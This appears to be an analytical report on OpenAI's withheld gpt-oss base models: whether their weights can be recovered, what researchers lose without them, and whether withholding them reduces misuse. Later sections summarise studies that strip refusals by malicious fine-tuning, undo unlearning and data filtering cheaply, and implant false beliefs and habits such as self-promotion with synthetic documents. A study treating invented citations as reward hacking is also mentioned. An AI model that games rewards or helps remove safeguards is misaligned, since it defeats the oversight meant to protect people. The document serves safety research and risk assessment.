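The rounding might help an outsider who wanted the base model rounded to the same format. Small changes often wouldn't move a weight from one allowed value to the next, so many of the published expert weights might already match, though the outsider couldn't tell which ones.

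### Work since 2024

Horwitz and colleagues called full fine-tuning the most general case and probably the hardest, and left it to future research. As of December 2026, there was no known method for recovering exact base weights without the low-rank condition. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) still treats Spectral DeTuning as the state of the art. It proposes a defence in which the developer removes the largest low-rank components of the base weights and hides them in encrypted LoRA corrections. Against this defence, Spectral DeTuning failed to recover Stable Diffusion 1.5 even from many variants, but *LoREnc* also considers only models adapted with LoRA.

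Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank updates in reinforcement learning, and these updates don't meet the low-rank condition. For square update matrices at 99% of full rank, the counting condition would require at least 10,000 variants.

Sparsity might offer another way to recover the base weights, although no published attempt is known. Suppose a developer published three models trained from one base by reinforcement learning, each with 86% of the weights unchanged, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If each run changed weights independently of the others, about 95% of the base weights would remain unchanged in at least two of the three models, and an outsider could find most of them by looking for values that match. In practice the proportion would be lower, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, about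 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

Comparing values in this way would recover only the rounded base weights, because reinforcement learning also makes changes so small that rounding erases them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms that such changes occur in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Rounded weights would be good enough for most purposes, since developers usually publish base models in bfloat16. The approach still needs several models from the same base, and supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI also used, leaves few weights unchanged.

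Other methods predict weights from a series of checkpoints and don't assume low rank. *Learning from Oblivion* (2025) fine-tuned a model on smaller and smaller subsets of its training data, so that it gradually forgot, and then projected the sequence of weights backwards. The aim was a model that performs as though it had trained on more data, so a successful prediction doesn't have to match any model that ever existed. Someone could try something similar with gpt-oss, but couldn't check the result against the real base model.

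### What outside information could add

Projecting backwards would work better with more checkpoints from OpenAI's own training run. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends a straight line through two checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run to predict later weights. The predicted models improved at competition mathematics when the line was extended a moderate distance, then got worse as small errors in its direction grew. An outsider with two early checkpoints of gpt-oss could extend the line backwards to estimate the weights at the start of reinforcement learning. The estimate would be approximate, and it would be of the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model.

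Published measurements of the base model would help less. If OpenAI disclosed the base model's loss on a known text, outsiders could reject candidates with a different loss, but each figure would add only one equation to a problem with billions of unknowns. A cryptographic hash of the base model's files, a short code that changes if any part of them does, would let anyone confirm a correct candidate but wouldn't help them find one.

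If a possible copy of the base model leaked, outsiders could test whether gpt-oss descends from it. *Neural Lineage* (2024) trains a detector to pick out a model's parent from a set of candidates. In tests that left one parent out of the set, the detector flagged more than 99% of the models descended from it as having no parent there. The tests used small image models, and a detector for gpt-oss would need to be trained on language models with known parents.

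Complete records of the post-training would be the most informative. In the simplest kind of training, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) sets out, each step computes new weights from the old ones:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(Bₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights before step t, Bₜ is the batch of examples, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. Undoing a step means finding the θₜ that leads to the known θₜ₊₁, and there is only one if the steps are small enough. Someone with every batch in order, the settings and the unrounded final weights could in principle work back to the base model one step at a time, if the original training and the reversal both used exact arithmetic.

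In practice, training rounds numbers at every step, and running it backwards can magnify the rounding errors. For gpt-oss, the records would also have to include every attempt the model made during reinforcement learning and the running averages that modern training methods keep for each weight. The data alone wouldn't be enough, because many different starting points could have led to the published weights, given different settings or a different order of examples. Only OpenAI is likely to have such records, and it presumably has the base model too.

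## What researchers lose without the original base model

Nobody outside OpenAI can recover the exact weights of the gpt-oss base models, so researchers who want one must use a substitute, such as Morris's gpt-oss-20b-base or another company's base model. How much they lose depends on how they would have used the original. Some researchers use a base model as a control, comparing it with the assistant made from it to see what post-training changed, and others use it as a starting point for new training.

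### The base model as a control

Language models sometimes invent citations. To test whether post-training makes this worse, researchers need the same model before and after post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that models available only through a company's servers offer no such pair, so researchers can't separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models. The study therefore used three series of public checkpoints, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2, each including the base model and the finished assistant.

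Two larger studies from 2026 show what such pairs can reveal. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, asked whether post-training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They took 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. The three benchmarks required a model to use software tools over several turns, for example to find a product on a simulated shopping site called WebShop. Each model made 128 attempts at each task. If c of n attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from them is a success is

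pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate.

The post-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and overtook them in most settings. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training made the model more consistent in both success and failure. The post-trained version solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, and the base model solved none that reliably. Larger base models overtook their post-trained versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model needed about three, while the 4-billion-parameter one still hadn't done so after 128.

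To put a single number on this, Oh and colleagues measured how much a model gains from repeated attempts, relative to how often it fails the first time:

S(K) = average over k from 1 to K − 1 of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's S. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple prompt and software that tolerated badly formatted tool calls. On one benchmark, this raised the average success rate of eight base models from 5.6% to 15.6% on a single attempt, and from 15.2% to 49.1% over 32 attempts. These aids made the post-trained models perform worse, so the researchers ran those models without them, and with written reasoning switched off where possible. The results therefore compare each model in a set-up that suits it, and don't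 entirely isolate the effect of the weights. The set-up also mattered in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026). On grade-school mathematics problems, base models beat their instruction-tuned versions when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the instruction-tuned models matched or beat them when it did.

The other large study, Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), used base models to trace a failure to its source. It tested whether six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers were often no better than chance (a d′ of zero). Sometimes d′ was negative, meaning that a model rated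 human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

Without the base models, a researcher might have blamed post-training for all of this. But on short chat messages, Qwen3 8B already scored −0.68 before post-training, compared with −0.80 after. Post-training had a larger effect on Gemma 3 12B, whose score on textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68. Scores fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Where developers had published intermediate checkpoints, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. For example, Apertus's score on textbook summaries dropped from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed near zero.

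The effect varies, and a few models improved with some wordings of the question. On a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, post-training corrected several base models that had answered badly. Researchers therefore still need the control, because they can't assume that post-training always changes performance in the same direction.

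### How a substitute would distort the comparison

Suppose a researcher ran either study on gpt-oss-20b, with Morris's model in place of the withheld base. For any score, they would measure

post-trained − substitute = (post-trained − base) − (substitute − base)

The first bracket is the effect researchers want to measure, and the second is the substitute's error. Because the substitute began as the post-trained model, its error is probably biased towards the post-trained score rather than random, which would make the effect of post-training look smaller than it was. If a quarter of the change remained after the recovery, an average fall of 0.34 would appear as about 0.26. The fine-tuning on web pages adds another error, which could raise or lower the estimate.

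Tests that allow many attempts are especially sensitive to differences between a substitute and the real base model. Say the real base model solves a task in 2% of attempts and post-training cuts that to 0.1%. In 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of at least one success and the post-trained model has a 12% chance. A substitute that solves the task in 0.5% of attempts would have a 47% chance. Nobody would notice the difference between 2% and 0.5% by reading samples, but it roughly halves the chance of at least one success. There is also no particular reason to expect training on web pages to restore a model's rare successes at using tools.

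Comparisons of the models' internals would be misleading in another way. Laubrock located the effect of post-training by running the first layers of one checkpoint and the remaining layers of the other, which works because both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights. Layers from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-20b-base could be combined the same way, but the experiment would show where Morris's correction acts, not where OpenAI's post-training did. If the correction covers only three layers, as he described it, the two models are identical in the other 21.

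A substitute can still support some conclusions, but as with the book excerpts, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If gpt-oss-20b-base solved a kind of problem that gpt-oss-20b never solves, the ability was very likely already in the released weights.

Some research on gpt-oss needs no base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internals of gpt-oss-20b with those of a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3, using a method that learns one set of internal features from both. One feature found only in gpt-oss-20b makes it assert that it is ChatGPT. Another controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When researchers suppress that feature, the model attempts the text but mostly makes it up. The comparison can't show when gpt-oss-20b acquired these features. OpenAI may have deliberately trained the model to identify as ChatGPT, or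 the model may have begun to pick up that identity in pretraining from conversations posted online. If researchers had the original base model, they could check whether it already had these features.

### Comparing one developer's pretraining with another's

Moonshot could compare Kimi K2 with Qwen3-235B only after post-training, because it did not have Qwen3's base model. In Moonshot's documentation, as copied by Unsloth, the K2 assistant scored 31.0 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the Qwen3 assistant scored 13.2. K2 may have learned far more facts in pretraining, or post-training may have made Qwen3 worse at producing facts it had also learned. In the same documentation, K2's base model scored 35.3 and Qwen2.5-72B, the older base model that Moonshot used instead, scored 10.3. This makes the first explanation more plausible, but only if Qwen3's pretraining resembled Qwen2.5's.

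*No Second Run* (2026) avoids the problem by using published base models. It fine-tunes a new 30-billion-parameter base model and five others from Alibaba, Nvidia and Google on the same six billion tokens, using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so differences in their test scores should come mainly from pretraining. The paper also compares its model with assistants that other developers had fully post-trained, but only as a reference point. gpt-oss-20b is close enough in size to be an interesting competitor, but without its base model it could appear only in this second, looser comparison. Fine-tuning Morris's substitute on the same data wouldn't fix that, because the substitute would retain effects of OpenAI's post-training, which the first comparison is meant to exclude.

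Other researchers have changed their plans because a base model was unavailable. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and instruction-tuned models' knowledge of population statistics, but omits the base version of Microsoft's Phi-4, which, according to the paper, was not released because of safety concerns. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) transfers the weight changes made by post-training from one kind of model to another. Because one pair of models lacked a public base checkpoint, it studies domain-specific fine-tuning for that pair instead.

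### The base model as a starting point

Alignment researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a false belief or a bad habit, for instance to check whether their tools can detect it. One common method is to write documents that treat the belief as true and train the model on them as ordinary text. Ideally, researchers would do this before post-training, but then they would have to repeat post-training every time they changed the documents. Most therefore train the finished assistant on the documents directly, which tends to damage it.

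Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a cheaper way to get closer to the ideal, which they call grafting. They train on the documents starting from the base model, which gives a weight change Δ, and add Δ to the assistant:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side is the base model's weights, plus the changes from training on the documents, plus the changes from the developer's existing post-training. This is an approximation, because post-training a model already trained on the documents would have changed the weights somewhat differently.

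They gave Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B four habits, such as self-promotion or bringing up animal welfare, and compared grafting with training the assistant directly. In the table, "real–invented gap" is the probability the model gives that real people, companies and drugs are real, minus the probability it gives that invented ones the documents never mention are real. Decisiveness is how strongly the model prefers one thing to another, averaged over many pairs. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

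| Model | Version | Shows the habit | Real–invented gap | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Unmodified | 24.5 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trained directly | 60.9 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 53.6 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unmodified | 27.2 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trained directly | 74.6 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Grafted | 42.5 | 66.1 | 73.3 |

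Direct training made the models less accurate on topics unrelated to the documents. After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave a 53% chance that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% for the unmodified model.

The grafted Llama showed the habits much less than the directly trained one, so its smaller damage may come partly from a weaker intervention. To account for this in a separate experiment with false facts on Qwen3-14B, the researchers stopped the direct training once it had instilled the beliefs about as strongly as grafting did. Decisiveness was still 60.1 with grafting, compared with 33.1 with direct training. But grafting falls short of the ideal method, which is to add the documents during mid-training and then post-train the model. When the researchers did this themselves with Qwen3-14B, the model was hardly more likely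 than a control to believe in invented things, while grafting raised that belief considerably.

The most relevant experiment for gpt-oss used the published stages of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Nutter and colleagues trained a separate weight change at each of several stages and added each one to the final assistant. The change trained on the base model left the assistant's decisiveness intact, at 63.4 compared with 61.3 for the unmodified assistant. The changes trained after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and on the finished model reduced it to between 31.9 and 44.2, so one stage of post-training was enough to remove the base model's advantage.

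Nobody has reported grafting from a recovered base model, and it is hard to predict how well it would work. Part of the weight change from training an assistant on plain documents probably makes it less of an assistant, and adding that part back would do damage. Morris's model already writes plain documents, so training it further might produce less of this harmful change, and grafting the result onto gpt-oss-20b might work reasonably well. But the model's weights are still close to gpt-oss-20b's, and whatever made the later Olmo 3 checkpoints bad starting points could remain. Researchers could test this by making a substitute base model from the final Olmo 3 model and adding it to the experiment as another starting point.

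A base model isn't always the better starting point. When Nutter and colleagues used conversations containing bad medical advice as training data, rather than documents, training the assistant directly made it give misaligned answers to 15% of unrelated questions. Grafting had almost no effect until they tripled the strength of the added weight change.

### Direct comparisons of the two starting points

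Companies that adapt a model to their own field also choose between training the base model and training the assistant. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil-well drilling, then tested how closely the models' answers to questions about such reports matched reference answers. Training a LoRA correction on the base model and adding it to the assistant gave better results than training the assistant directly, for both models and at every checkpoint tested. At full strength, the corrections trained on the assistants made them worse at answering the questions than they were before this training.

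In the same study, training the assistants directly on questions and answers, which requires no base model, gave the best results of any single method, 75.7% for Qwen and 75.5% for Llama. The best scores with corrections transferred from the base model were 71.9% and 68.5%. These scores measure resemblance to a reference answer, not accuracy, and they come from one specialised dataset. Still, they suggest that a company with good examples of the task it cares about would lose little by not having the base model.

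A team that has only documents to train an assistant on can rewrite them first. *IKnow* (2025) turns plain text into instruction-like exercises so that an assistant can learn from it without losing its ability to answer. When the researchers trained every weight of a small Llama assistant on plain text, its score on a question-answering test fell from 34.7 to 0.2. Training on the exercises instead raised the score from 34.7 to between 35.5 and 36.8. The exercises beat plain text in 19 of 24 comparisons. Training on plain text with LoRA also avoided the collapse.

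The best evidence that it matters little whether researchers start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one comes from *Intern-S1* (2025), which describes a scientific model built on Qwen3. Its developers compared the two starting points on a small model, with and without further pretraining. After fine-tuning, the two did about equally well, except that the instruction-tuned model was better at programming. The developers also worried that an instruction-tuned model's outputs would vary too little for reinforcement learning. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the base model, and they judged that they could make up for a gap of that size by adjusting the settings.

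This seems to contradict the drilling and grafting studies, but the aims were different. The Intern-S1 developers put the model through a full post-training afterwards, which could repair any damage to its assistant behaviour. Guerra and Nutter and their colleagues wanted to keep the post-training the model already had. So a well-funded developer who plans to redo post-training can probably start from gpt-oss as released. Someone who wants to add knowledge to the existing assistant without damaging it would benefit more from the base model, and is less likely to be able to afford a full post-training.

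### When equal benchmark scores hide a difference

A substitute that matched the base model on every benchmark might still respond differently to new training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or safety text consisting of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing.

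One copy of the model had finished pretraining on web text and the other on safety text. The two were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Both then received the same preference training for helpfulness, which tends to reduce refusals. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy, even though the safety-text copy had not refused more to begin with. Under reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

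The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points on XSTest, one of the three sets of harmful requests, and the copy trained on it first lost 50.7.

The effect shrank as the base model's earlier training grew. The safety text's advantage was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after four trillion. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, so the last 500 million probably had little such effect. For the same reason, the web text Morris used, at most 197 million tokens, is unlikely to matter much in itself.

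Post-training is a much larger difference between the substitute and the original. Morris's model has been through all of OpenAI's post-training, and other reverted models have tended to relearn their old behaviour faster. If a researcher applied a new method of safety training to gpt-oss-20b-base and the model quickly learned to refuse, they couldn't tell whether the method was good or the model was relearning what OpenAI had taught it. Running benchmarks beforehand wouldn't help them tell, since Lu and colleagues' copies also scored similarly on those.

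### Who can do without the original

Most people who want a base model don't need the original one behind gpt-oss. A novelist who wants prose without an assistant's mannerisms, or a developer who wants varied text to train another model on, can judge the output by reading it, and gpt-oss-20b-base may well be good enough. If it isn't, they can use true base models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek or the Allen Institute, some of which are newer than gpt-oss and some much larger. Someone who has the compute for many attempts at a hard problem, and can recognise a correct solution, can use those models to get the wider coverage that Oh and colleagues measured. Most users seem to work with post-trained models anyway, judging by the download figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

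Researchers can also use other developers' models to study many of the scientific questions. Whether post-training creates abilities or sharpens existing ones is a question about language models in general, and the studies above answered parts of it without gpt-oss. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are better for this than a gpt-oss base model would be, because they let researchers study each stage of post-training separately and come with the training data.

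Without the original base model, researchers lose evidence about OpenAI's own methods. gpt-oss had much the same post-training as o4-mini, so comparing it with its base would give outsiders a rare chance to see what a leading company's post-training does. Oh and colleagues found that post-training sharpened some models considerably more than others, with the strongest effect in Gemma 4 and the mildest in Qwen3.5. An average over other model families is therefore a poor guide to the effect of OpenAI's post-training. This loss affects few researchers, but neither a substitute nor another company's model can give them the same evidence.

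### Giving selected researchers access

A developer can withhold a base model from the public and still let some researchers use it. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-4, but it gave some outsiders access to the base model, gpt-4-base, over the internet. By some accounts, access was easy to get and most outsiders had little interest in the base model because the assistant was much more useful.

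Access of this kind would be enough for much of the work on controls. Oh and colleagues needed only to sample from their models. Laubrock's main comparison needed the probabilities of two possible answers. Researchers could even use this access to measure the divergence between Morris's model and the original. They would sample a large amount of text from the original base model, along with the probability it gave each token, compute the probabilities that their own copy of gpt-oss-20b-base gives the same tokens, and average the difference between the log probabilities. OpenAI wouldn't have to release any weights, or even the full list of probabilities at each step. It could also run the calculation itself and publish the result.

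Remote access would not support research on the model's internals. Laubrock's stitching, the classifiers trained on internal activity and any subtraction of one set of weights from another all require the weights, or at least software that exposes what happens inside the network. Grafting requires training the base model and obtaining the resulting weight change. A developer could run the training and return only the weight change, which the researcher could add to the public gpt-oss weights, but the developer would then have to offer more than plain text generation.

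The developer also decides who gets access and for how long. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives a permanent identifier for each open checkpoint, so anyone can rerun the experiment on the same files. For models behind a company's interface, it can give only a dated version, and if the company retires that version, nobody can check the result. Researchers who depend on a developer's permission may also be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass the developer.

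Lending the weights themselves to vetted researchers would allow every experiment described here, but others would need the same permission to repeat them, and a single leak would effectively make the weights public. As of December 2026, there was no known public offer of either kind of access to the gpt-oss base model.

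## Whether withholding the base model reduces misuse

Withholding a base model costs some researchers something, and the obvious defence is that it also keeps the model from people who would misuse it. OpenAI has never publicly given this as its reason for gpt-oss, but the argument can be set out in steps:

1. A base model has had no training to refuse harmful requests.
2. Some people who want to do harm would use a base model as it is.
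3. They could not, or would not, remove the refusals from the post-trained model.
4. No other model they can get would serve them as well.
5. Withholding the base model therefore prevents some harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the claim about other models, which is easy to overlook. The argument's strength also depends on whether the person can fine-tune a model or can only download and run one.

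### People who only download and run models

Someone who asks gpt-oss for dangerous help will usually get a refusal. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the released models scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because they always refused. The withheld base model hasn't been trained to refuse and wouldn't do so consistently.

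A raw base model is a poor source of step-by-step help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes post-training as the stage that brings out a model's capabilities in "a human-usable form". If a procedure fails halfway through, an assistant can suggest what went wrong, while a base model may just continue writing the user's complaint.

A base model can still answer single questions when the prompt is suitably formatted. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) skipped instruction tuning in *Deep Ignorance* because they tested their models one question at a time, which doesn't require a fluent chatbot. Base models trail post-trained models by more on long tasks, where Oh and colleagues found that they catch up only over many attempts. Repeated attempts help someone who can recognise a correct answer, which a novice in a laboratory usually can't.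 Novices, who most need the base model to be usable as it is, would therefore get the least from it.

This reply is weaker for harms that require fluent text but no expertise, such as fake reviews, spam or harassment. A base model is good at imitating online writing, and the user can judge the result by reading it. Withholding the base model probably has its best chance of preventing harm in these cases, which OpenAI's study of biology and cybersecurity doesn't cover.

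Even then, the downloader can turn to other models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A downloader can use one of these without knowing how to fine-tune, and most people seeking harmful help would presumably prefer it to a base model because it still follows instructions. Those who want a base model can download DeepSeek's or the one Morris made from gpt-oss-20b.

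### People who can fine-tune

Refusals are a minor obstacle to anyone who can fine-tune a model. Casper and colleagues say that current defences withstand at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when tested by researchers who did not invent them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the compute needed to undo such defences as negligible.

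A person with these skills might still gain from the base model if the developer had used post-training to remove knowledge, a technique called unlearning. The base model would still have that knowledge, so publishing it would spare an attacker the work of reversing the unlearning. Withholding it helps only to the extent that this work is hard, and at present it isn't very hard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, applied a common unlearning method to a one-billion-parameter model whose pretraining had already left out most medical text. After unlearning, it took about 150,000 tokens of medical text to restore the model's performance on such text, up from about 100,000. OpenAI doesn't report any unlearning for gpt-oss, so the base model probably has no knowledge that the company deliberately removed afterwards.

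The base model might also be a better starting point for teaching a model hazardous knowledge. It was better when Nutter and colleagues used documents to implant habits and false beliefs, but no published test with hazardous knowledge is known. Any advantage would matter only to an attacker who already had documents containing that knowledge and the skill to use them.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

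OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to bypass its refusals and that the company couldn't then revoke access. Wallace and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, as an attacker would. They call this test malicious fine-tuning.

The imagined attacker has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They can do a lot of extra post-training but can't make a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The question was whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

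The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it still performed as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained two specialised versions, one on biology data and using a web browser, and the other on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.

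For comparison they used o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company had judged to be below High. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table compares the biology version of gpt-oss with these models and with human experts.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
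|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Lower | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Higher than all three |

The 80% expert score is for the experts' most common answers. On the same test, four out of five individual experts scored 63% or less, and every model scored higher than 63%. o3 also came out ahead on laboratory know-how when OpenAI tested the release version for its model card. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

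Fine-tuning improved performance less in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the specialised model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

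OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it let outsiders review the method. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models, so an attacker could have got more out of them than the scores suggest. But the researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their specialised datasets were small and their software for running the model was simple. They also caution that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step.

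### Whether the safety case relied on the missing base model

OpenAI says it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests and resist attempts to hijack them. It doesn't list withholding the base model as a safeguard. Its decision to release the models also rested on tests of a version that no longer refused requests. If a non-refusing gpt-oss-120b with extra biology training falls short of the High capability threshold, the base model without further training almost certainly does too.

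The study depends on the missing base model in a narrower way, because it measured only the worst that an attacker could do from the post-trained checkpoint. An attacker with both checkpoints could use whichever was more useful, so the worst case would be

max(harm from post-trained checkpoint, harm from base model)

This can't be lower than the figure OpenAI estimated, and it could be higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining, for instance on the documents OpenAI filtered out, might have achieved more than their reinforcement learning did. A base model would be a natural starting point for this pretraining. But the attacker would then have to supply the post-training that makes gpt-oss good at reasoning, and OpenAI assumed that its attacker couldn't build a model that capable on its own.

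OpenAI has the base model and could have repeated the test starting from it. Without that result, OpenAI's safety case does not show that publishing the base model would have been safe, and it does not rely on withholding the model as a protection.

### What filtering does that withholding can't

Filtering the pretraining data affects the base model and every later checkpoint. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially about hazardous biology, from gpt-oss's pretraining data by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Anything the model didn't learn as a result is missing from both the withheld base model and any base-like model that an outsider makes from the released weights.

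These measures may have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cuts to its biology data. After both models were given similar training to stop them refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, which goes slightly further than the experiment, since it tested the halving of the biology datasets. OpenAI doesn't say whether o4-mini's training data also went through the GPT-4o filters. If it did, the comparison can't show whether those filters worked.

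A stricter filter on pretraining data can remove more of a model's dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else.

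The researchers then tried to give the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence added after pretraining.

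Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. They filtered medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model whose training skipped individual medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

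### How much effort it takes to undo filtering

Later experiments make filtering look less durable in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences as language models learn from text. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen a filter that removed medical documents. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they used some of those documents for a training step that made the model worse at predicting them.

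| Experiment | Model size | Removed material | Effort to undo the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text related to biological threats | Up to 305 million tokens; under $100 of computing, as Maiwald and colleagues estimate |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1 billion | Medical text | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | 1 billion | Medical text | 2.09 million tokens |
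| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing |

The first two figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they don't measure the same thing. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the filtered model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model can get much better at that by learning the articles' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer specialised questions, which requires knowing the facts. Their unfiltered model was also larger than Glarou and Jaggi's and had trained on far more text, so their filtered model had to improve more to match it.

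In both cases the computing is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data. They used an existing collection of about 24,000 documents on a harmless proxy for dangerous biology. That collection and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Data was no obstacle in the protein experiment, because the missing sequences came from a public database. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also warns that fine-tuning may restore harmful abilities to biological models despite filtering.

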